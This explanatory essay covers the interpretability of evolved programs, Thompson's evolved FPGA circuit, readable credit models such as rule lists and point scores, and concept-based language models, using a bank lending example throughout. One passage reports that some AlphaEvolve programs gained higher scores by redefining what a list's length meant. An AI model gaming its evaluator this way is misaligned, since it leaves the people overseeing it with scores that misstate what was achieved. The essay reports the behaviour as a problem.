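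Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may introduce biases or inaccuracies, but claims about a formula are easier to check than claims about a neural network. A reader can check whether an input mentioned in the description appears in the formula. Because an input can appear without affecting the output, as A and I do in the term (A − A)I, the reader can also change its value and see whether the output changes. Omissions from the description are harder to notice, but simplifying the formula first helps because it leaves less to compare with the description.

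### Programs evolved by language models

Language models can also write the programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model replaces random mutation. It reads some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions, which an automatic evaluator runs and scores. The model produces ordinary code, usually with comments and meaningful variable names, so the result looks much more like a programmer's work than a traditional evolved tree does.

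Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The evolved programs usually searched for a solution rather than containing one. Each had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and started from the best solution found so far. The final answer often came from a series of specialised programs. The researchers concede that these programs are not easy to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the objects the programs find.

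In other runs, the researchers asked for a program that would solve a problem at every size. One example was the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Someone reading the program could see how it built the set, but not why the construction always worked. A separate AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

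Suppose a language model evolved the lending formula and wrote the comment "short history and poor area together signal high risk" beside the 30-point penalty. The code shows that the program subtracts 30 points. The comment gives a reason for the penalty, but a fitness score based only on the program's predictions wouldn't change if the comment were false.

Length is a problem here too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve's programs were often over 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly judged them by their scores, by pictures of what the programs constructed, and by AI-written summaries that gave only a vague idea of the strategy. One mathematician couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some programs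 also got better scores by illegitimate means, such as redefining what the length of a list meant. Readable code helps in such cases because a person who finds the right lines can see the trick, whereas the score only makes the program look successful.

### Evolved programs as hypotheses about behaviour

If an evolved program makes the bank's decisions, a correct reading of the program faithfully explains how it reached them. Researchers can also evolve a program to imitate something else, such as a person or a neural network. The program is then a post-hoc explanation of what it imitates, and it may predict that behaviour well while working quite differently.

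Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to study repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people playing against 15 simple computer opponents, and ran four language models against the same opponents. AlphaEvolve then searched for programs that predicted each player's next move. It rewarded programs for predicting accurately on games not used for fitting and for being simple, as measured by an estimate of how much effort the code takes to understand.

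Many programs of different complexity predicted almost equally well, so the researchers picked the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move followed each other move, which lets a player exploit more complicated habits. Gemini did win more often than people. When the researchers refitted each program to the other players' games, the program for people predicted the language models' moves less well than the programs evolved for those models.

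These results are good evidence that people and the language models played differently, but weaker evidence about what was going on inside either. Wang and colleagues call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses" and suggest looking inside the language models to see whether anything there corresponds to the counts.

Preferring the simplest program that fits can even select the wrong mechanism. Suppose an auditor who sees only the lending model's decisions evolves a formula to imitate them. The earlier formula without a hidden unit, 30 + 30I − 10T − 10A, matches every decision. It has 13 nodes, two fewer than the shortest evolved form of the real model given above, so a search that rewards brevity would rank it higher.

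### Is genetic programming inherently explainable?

Supporters of genetic programming often present it as the transparent alternative to neural networks. Banzhaf and Bakurov call it a "white-box" method because it works with discrete structures and makes the relationship between inputs and predictions explicit. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*. They regard small symbolic models as interpretable, but say that long genetic programs, like very deep decision trees and neural networks with billions of weights, can be hard to understand because of their size.

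In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) writes that most current approaches struggle to fulfil their potential for interpretability, and that bloat seems to be built into any evolution guided by a fitness score. Trujillo therefore replaced evolution with a procedure that builds formulas by joining pieces two at a time, an idea inspired by Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Given suitable starting pieces, the procedure consistently recovered the exact formula on test problems where standard genetic programming struggled.

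A simpler remedy is to penalise long programs during the search, but the evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues warn that strict size limits can remove useful pieces of code. Wolfson and colleagues left out a length penalty partly because other researchers had reported harmful effects. But they also cite Kenneth Kinnear's experiments on evolving sorting programs, in which a penalty made the programs shorter and more likely to work on every list.

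Short programs can also be hard to understand. Mitchell's rules for updating a row of cells had a fixed length, so they could not bloat, but they were still unreadable. The lending formula and the equivalent neural network are easy to read mainly because they are small and their inputs have clear meanings.

Genetic programming does make some work easier. An auditor can look up where an input appears, test any subtree separately, and sometimes prove that two versions of a formula always agree. A bank can also set a maximum formula length in advance, as it could with other kinds of readable model. A program's instructions do what the rules of its programming language specify, so a reader can infer its behavior more reliably than from the diagram of a circuit evolved directly in hardware.

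## An evolved circuit that was studied for years

Adrian Thompson evolved the best-known circuit of this kind at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how he used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip to tell a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles per second) from a 10 kHz tone. He could print out every setting of the finished circuit, but he and a colleague took until 1999 to explain most of how it worked, and they never fully explained one part.

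### Evolving a circuit on a real chip

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small components called cells, whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine two or three of them in a simple logical operation, and pass on the result. It could also pass one neighbour's signal directly to another. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

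The tones were square waves, which switch between a low and a high voltage. The circuit's output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Most digital chips have a clock, a regular signal that keeps their components in step, and a circuit can use it to time a wave by counting ticks. Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds. The 10 kHz tone stays high for about 50,000 nanoseconds at a time, and the 1 kHz tone for about 500,000.

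The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. Apart from some scaling, the fitness score was:

| average output during 1 kHz − average output during 10 kHz |

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so either tone could be the one that produced 5 volts. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49. Testing one circuit took five seconds. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. His earlier experiments had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, and the search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

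The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever input it received. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it gave an almost perfect 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. Later circuits stopped working this way, and for a long period their output was irregular. By generation 2,800, the voltages for the two tones had swapped. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100.

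The strange waveforms suggested that the cells weren't behaving as ordinary logic. A cell is made of transistors that amplify strongly, so its voltage normally jumps to one extreme or the other, which engineers treat as 0 or 1. Engineers use clocks or similar constraints to give the voltages time to settle, especially in loops, where a cell's output feeds back into its own input. Thompson imposed no such constraints. The search scored only the final output, so evolved circuits could rely on anything the silicon did between input and output.

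### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson first looked for parts that could not affect the output. He traced every path to the output through the cells and wires, and removed everything else from the diagram. This left about half of the original cells and wires, with many loops among them.

A connected cell may still do nothing useful, so he next tried fixing cells at constant values, much as researchers ablate hidden units in a neural network. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit for longer than during evolution. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. It repeated this to build up the largest set of cells that the circuit could work without.

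The program made mistakes in one corner of the grid. Holding any one cell there constant did so little harm that the test did not detect it, but once the program had held them all constant, the damage was obvious. Thompson had to check these cells himself, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for any occasional spikes. An auditor who ablates a neural network one unit at a time and ignores every tiny effect could make the same mistake.

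Thompson counted 32 cells in the working circuit. He had already removed a few of the cells that he could not fix without harm from the diagram, because no path led from them to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay when the tone changed. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's performance. That cell's own output was not used, but two of the circuit's live connections passed through it to other cells.

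Thompson concluded that these unconnected cells must influence their immediate neighbours through something other than the normal wiring. He suggested that the influence might travel through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage in one part of the chip disturbs a nearby part.

### Other chips and other temperatures

If the circuit depended on details of the silicon, moving it should worsen its performance. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations in the new region, evolution had restored perfect performance. Thompson later found that the circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Chips of the same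 model differ slightly in their delays and electrical properties.

Temperature also affected the circuit. During evolution, the chip's case had been at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. The circuit still distinguished low tones from high ones, but the frequencies at which its output changed had shifted. When hot, its output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When cold, its output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes rose to 5 volts.

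One would expect this of a circuit without a clock, which can measure time only by physical properties that vary with temperature. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits by scoring every candidate on about ten chips, each from a different batch and held at a different temperature. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly.

### Measuring a pulse while nothing happens

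Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then tried to find out how the circuit measured time. They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit this implied. The drawing had three parts, which they called A, B and C, and all of them contained loops.

The drawing showed that a high input stops most of the circuit. An OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is, so a signal arriving at the other input through a loop has no effect. A high input blocks one gate after another in this way, and within 20 nanoseconds it has blocked every loop in parts A and B. The only loop left is in part C. It feeds its own value back to itself, which tends to hold the output steady.

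During evolution, the circuit was tested only on continuous tones. Thompson and Layzell found that it also responded correctly to single pulses. A short high pulse switched the output to 5 volts, further short pulses left it there, and one long pulse switched it back to 0. The output changed only after the pulse had ended. The time between pulses made no difference.

| Event | Time in nanoseconds |
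|---|---|
| A signal crosses one cell | less than 5 |
| A and B stop after the input goes high | 20 |
| The input stays high in a 10 kHz tone | about 50,000 |
| The input stays high in a 1 kHz tone | about 500,000 |
| The output settles after the input goes low | 200 |

The circuit is therefore inactive for almost the whole pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, its output depends on how long the pulse was. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. This type of chip uses power mainly when its internal voltages change, and its power use fell to the resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while it still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse. Finally, they used two spare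 cells to build a detector for spikes too brief to show up at a pin, and it found none.

They then tried to reproduce the behaviour elsewhere. They couldn't get a computer simulation to tell the tones apart, even when they varied the delays and the stray capacitance, which is the ability of nearby pieces of metal and silicon to store a little charge. Next they built the circuit from separate small chips, copying how the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but that didn't work either. Both failures suggested that the timing depended on some property of the original chip that was missing from the logic drawing and their models.

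### A clue from an ancestor

Thompson and Layzell found a simpler version of the mechanism in the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the logic diagrams of the two circuits were identical. The mutations had changed only details that should not have mattered, such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use.

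The final circuit has similar oscillations inside part A. When the input goes low, A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady 0 or 5 volts. Thompson and Layzell understood this step well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

It also explained the unconnected cells, which act by finely adjusting signal delays. B and C can read the oscillation correctly only if the signals from A reach them with the right delays. All the unconnected cells lie on or beside those signals' paths, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't settle whether the cells affect the delays through the power supply, electromagnetic coupling or something else.

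Thompson and Layzell could not explain how part A starts differently after a long pulse. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and the chip's own heat. Their best guess was that a small charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse, but they couldn't identify where.

### Parts without separate jobs

Engineers usually divide a system into parts with separate jobs and limit how those parts interact, because otherwise they could not work out the design. Other people can then understand the system by learning what each part is for. Evolution selects circuits by how well the whole circuit performs, regardless of how it is organized, so an evolved system may not have such divisions.

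Thompson's circuit can be partly divided by function. Part A produces the oscillation, and parts B and C interpret it. But C also holds the output steady the rest of the time, and for a moment after each pulse it interacts with both A and B. Unconnected cells have no function in the logic drawing, so anyone who insisted on naming every cell's purpose would have to leave them out or invent a purpose for them.

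Neural networks can be similarly untidy, since one hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things. But while Thompson's circuit needed something that its complete settings left out, anyone with a network's weights can copy it to another computer and expect nearly the same outputs. An explanation of the network therefore does not normally depend on the physics of a particular chip.

### Could it suddenly fail?

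An engineer thinking of using the circuit might not care how it measures time, but would want to know whether it will keep working. Even a simple system with loops can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour without any outside cause. Evolution had tested each circuit for only five seconds, so it could easily have selected one with this fault.

Thompson and Layzell concluded, without explaining the circuit's timing, that long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely. The logic returns to a fixed state every time the input goes high. With a 1 kHz tone this happens a thousand times a second, so an unusual pattern in the loops has no time to build up.

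The fixed logic state doesn't include whatever stores the pulse's length in part A's unexplained effect, so earlier pulses could affect later ones. But one long pulse was enough to switch the output back after several short ones, which suggests that little carries over. The argument assumes that the input keeps going high, and it doesn't cover ageing or large changes in temperature. It is still much better evidence of reliability than running the circuit for a few weeks without a fault.

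Answering this question required only a particular fact about the loops, though a complete explanation would have answered more questions. Similarly, the bank can tell the refused applicant whether her address affected its decision without knowing why the hidden unit has its weight.

### How the story changed in retelling

Popular accounts often present the circuit as a complete mystery. *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007) reports that nobody "had the foggiest notion how it worked". It also says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells stopped the circuit distinguishing the tones, most likely because of magnetic fields, but Thompson's own tests had found that some of these cells had only small effects. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, also reports that the team couldn't work out how the system operated, which was a fair summary in 1997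 but not after the second study.

Researchers have repeated parts of this version too. The circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and made only occasional errors somewhat beyond that, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolved programs and machines, says it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. The collection also attributes the influence of the unconnected cells to electromagnetic coupling, one of Thompson's two early suggestions, and does not mention the later finding about delays.

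### Later attempts on modern chips

Other researchers could not easily repeat the experiment, because Xilinx stopped making the chip soon afterwards. The chip was unusual because its configuration format was published, so researchers knew what every bit did. Later manufacturers kept their formats secret, and work of this kind almost stopped until engineers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

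Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve a simpler circuit, which produces pulses at a chosen rate. They then loaded it into three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency greatly until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. Like Thompson's circuit, this one depended on its own chip and temperature, but it was far more fragile.

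*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported another tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 by following Thompson's experiment. This circuit is evidence that his success was not peculiar to one chip. But it cannot show what stored the pulse length in the original, because the two chips have different structures and the searches may have found different mechanisms. Nobody seems to have published an explanation of that part of Thompson's circuit since 1999.

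## Using a model that can be read instead

Thompson and Layzell had to study whatever circuit evolution produced, but a bank can decide before training a lending model that its staff must be able to read it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She thinks that organisations making decisions with serious consequences should stop training opaque models and explaining them afterwards.

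### Why Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation

Rudin writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". Suppose a bank explains its neural network with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the network completely, the bank could use the imitation instead. Otherwise, the imitation is wrong about some applicants. If it agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

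A model that imitates another may use different inputs, even if its outputs are nearly identical. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

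The argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. The statement "With an address elsewhere, you would have had the loan" is true of the lending model and isn't meant to replace it. Such statements are incomplete, though, and Rudin thinks that does harm too. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges who receive its scores don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see what was missing and allow for it.

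Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of people will have at least one error in their records.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models usually don't make much worse predictions, at least for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of missed payments. A bank wouldn't be persuaded to use them otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading its models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

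### Rule lists, point scores and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader checks in order, stopping at the first that applies. The lending model needs only four lines:

| Line | Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has an inadequate income | refuse |
| 2 | Otherwise, has a long credit history | approve |
| 3 | Otherwise, lives outside a poor area | approve |
| 4 | Anyone else | refuse |

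This gives the right decision for all eight possible applicants. It also shows the address rule immediately, whereas an auditor using matched applications could miss it.

Programs can learn such lists from data. CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, looks for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took under a minute to find the best list for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

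A point score adds up small whole numbers. Doctors have used hand-made ones for decades, and a program called RiskSLIM now learns them from data. One of its scores estimates the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points mean a risk of 73.1 percent. The earlier lending formula without a hidden unit is equivalent to a point score that gives 3 points for an adequate income, subtracts 1 for a short history and 1 for a poor address, and approves the loan at 2 or more.

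Additive models replace the points with curves:

Score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Each input has its own curve, which the bank can plot, and the score is the sum of the curves' heights plus a constant b. Because each curve involves only one input, a plain additive model can't reproduce the lending model's extra 30-point penalty for a short history together with a poor address. Extended versions add a surface for each important pair of inputs.

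A model in a readable form can still be too complicated to read. According to Rudin, older tree-building programs might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces in additive models with pairs are often too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. Koike therefore allows only one shape, a smooth hill that can be steeper on one side. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

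Rudin points out that a long model can still give short reasons if it consists of separate grounds for refusal. The lending model would become "refuse if income is inadequate, or if a short history and a poor address occur together". The refused applicant needs to hear only the second ground, which is the complete reason for her refusal. If both grounds apply to an applicant, he should hear both, because fixing one would not get him the loan.

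### Many good models for the same data

The point score and the four-line table reach the same decisions by different rules, and real datasets often allow far more variety. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four conflicting accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains every model f, of the kinds under consideration, that is nearly as good as the best:

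loss(f) ≤ (lowest possible loss) + ε

The loss measures prediction error, and ε is how much extra error the analyst will tolerate.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best one, probably contains a readable model. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance of it, as a deep decision tree usually has a shallower tree that behaves much like it. If the set has room for 50 non-overlapping regions with that distance as their radius, each region contains a simple model, so the set contains at least 50 simple models.

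They also explain why the set should be large for problems like lending. Whether someone repays depends partly on luck, such as whether they lose their job. Complicated models tend to fit the luck in the training data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler ones anyway, and a larger share of simpler models do nearly as well as the best. The set can be tiny when the outcome follows exactly from a complicated rule, as an opaque model's outputs do. It can therefore be easier to find a simple model that predicts defaults well than one that imitates a particular neural network.

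The same effect limits what even a faithful explanation can show. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. They measured ranking accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much the loss rose.

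| Model | AUC | Outside risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit enquiries scrambled | Share of credit limit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The differences in AUC are smaller than the variation between test samples, but each model relied most on a different input. An applicant refused by the logistic regression might correctly learn that the reason was using too much of her credit limit, although an equally good model would have ignored how much she used.

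The lending model's address rule could be just as optional. Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 20 had an adequate income, a short history and a poor address, and 11 of those 20 defaulted. With the address rule, the model refuses all 20 and is right about 11 of them. Without it, the model approves all 20 and is right about 9. That is two fewer correct decisions in 1,000, a difference that another sample could easily reverse. "You were refused because of your short history and your address" would be faithful to the model, even though a model without the address rule would fit the data almost as well.

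An auditor can test whether the bank needed to use address by looking at all the models that fit the data well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes measuring a variable's importance across this whole class. If some good model gives address no importance, the bank didn't need it. For short decision trees, a program called TreeFARMS can list every near-best tree, usually within minutes. Rudin and colleagues note that such a list would also let someone check a firm's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate.

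### What readability costs in accuracy

The FICO competition is Rudin's favourite example. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, since they didn't expect a readable one to perform as well. An eight-layer neural network reached an AUC of 0.792, slightly lower than the scores of both readable models in the table above. A decision tree with seven endpoints classified about 72 percent of cases correctly, the same as the network.

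Other comparisons are less favourable, though the gaps are often small. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that on tables, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly when the tables are small, but boosted trees, which combine many trees into one prediction, generally beat neural networks. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which beat the standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested and matched or came slightly below a popular boosted-tree program. Good readable models can also take longer to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train.

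*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model, which had an AUC of 0.917, with an additive model, which had 0.900. It makes a case for keeping the opaque model and explaining it, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations were nearly as accurate as the model's own. But that accuracy is an average, and the refused applicant needs an explanation that is correct in her case. Günther and colleagues suspect that post-hoc explanations can be useful for every applicant only if the model is already simple, in which case the bank needs them less.

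*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a larger gap. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression, which turns a readable weighted sum into a probability, reached an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network reached 0.792. Given 100 random pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, the network would rank about six more correctly, a difference that would matter to a bank. But logistic regression is an old method, and a modern additive model might have closed some of the gap.

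Neither model received sensitive traits such as ethnicity, yet both approved a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group much less often. The group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants with the logistic regression and 0.58 times with the network, both well below the 0.8 rule of thumb. A readable model can therefore be unfair too, so an auditor still has to compare approval rates.

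Alcarva found ways to reduce the unfairness with little loss of predictive performance. Giving some training examples more weight than others raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Another method, which penalises a model during training if a second model can guess an applicant's group from its output, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Both figures are better than those of the untreated logistic regression, so fairness alone would have been a poor reason for a bank to choose the readable model.

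Rudin has suggested a law forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs as well. Given Alcarva's figures, this law would let the bank keep its network unless someone found a better readable model. Rudin's weaker proposal would require firms to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would show the public how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

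### When testing might matter more than reading

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than verifying its accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they could see that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a diagnostic system has passed good trials, and should not reject it for a less accurate one that doctors can read.

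The argument for using a model that can't be read is strongest where readable models perform worse. Nobody has a short list of rules that recognises tumours in scans or translates Japanese. No readable model comes close to the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins, but biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory.

Testing can miss problems. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Such a network could pass every test at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment, and looking at what it used would reveal the problem sooner. Lending decisions are also hard to test, because a bank finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the refused applicant would have.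 It can't measure how often it wrongly refuses people like her, so London's argument is weaker for loans than for aspirin.

Rudin and colleagues would still accept an opaque model when it is perfectly accurate, when nobody needs a reason for its output, as in tracing the outline of an organ in a scan, or when there is no practical way to build a readable one.

Rudin has tried to shrink that last category for images. Her group adds a final layer to an image network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These comparisons determine the answer, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such networks were as accurate as unrestricted ones. But the earlier layers, which calculate how similar two throats are,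 remain opaque.

### Building readability into language models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each hidden unit had only a few connections to trace.

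The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do each one. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The model used one internal value to detect an opening quotation mark and another to record its type, then copied the type to the end. The mechanism had 12 parts and nine connections. Fixing everything else at its average value hardly affected performance on the task, but removing the mechanism ruined it.

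In another task, the model had to close either a plain list or a list inside a list. It estimated the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The model did fail on long lists, as did similar ordinary models. Correctly predicting a new failure in this way is much better evidence that the model is understood than describing how it succeeds.

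Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Each of the three mechanisms they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose those three because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

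A company called Guide Labs has taken a cheaper route. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled over a trillion word fragments of training text with them. Just before its output, the model has to express its internal state in terms of concepts, so that the score for each possible word fragment is an exact sum:

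Score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model develops the unnamed concepts for itself, and has about three times as many of them as named ones. Before its final training in following instructions, the two kinds together made up 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions, but that figure doesn't show how much came from named concepts. The researchers tried removing the part that neither kind accounts for, but kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much without it.

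In smaller models trained with widely varying amounts of computation, the concept layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent using at least twice as much computation. After it was trained to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of tests, on which five comparable models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4 percent. These results are respectable for the amount of computation used, but all the comparison models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has yet tried the method on a model near the current frontier.

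The sum is exact only for the last step. If Steerling-8B judged loan applications, the bank could see that a concept such as "poor neighbourhood" had pushed it towards "refuse", but not how the earlier layers had arrived at that concept. A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues discourage this by sometimes substituting the correct labels during training, but they phase this out before training ends. An auditor would still have to check whether "poor neighbourhood" also carried information about race.

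Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes leaving the language model opaque but not using it to make the decision. Leonelli argues that Rudin's advice assumed organisations could still choose between readable and opaque models, and that language models have removed that choice in many settings. Under the proposal, a language model would extract facts from documents, a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities) would reach the conclusion, and a language model would put the result into words. If the facts contradicted each other, the network would prompt the language model to check the documents again.

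A bank could do the same with the four-line table. The language model would read an applicant's payslips and letters, fill in the values of I, T and A, and leave the decision to the table. Leonelli admits that translating text into variables is the least certain part of the design. If the language model misread a payslip and recorded an adequate income as inadequate, the bank would refuse the applicant under line 1, for a reason that was readable but false.

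## What to tell the person affected

Even a bank that can read its whole model has to decide what to put in a refusal letter. The refused applicant may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to do better next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from advice, which aims to change a future one. An applicant who asks for advice assumes the decision was sound, while one who contests it suspects a mistake, which the bank may prefer her not to find.

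### Three notices for one refusal

To understand the refusal, she needs the rule that decided her case:

> We refused your application because you have a short credit history and live in an area that we class as poor. Because your income is adequate, neither would have led to a refusal by itself. You scored 30 points, and we lend at 50 or more.

This notice leaves out her SHAP values, which wouldn't show that the refusal took both problems together.

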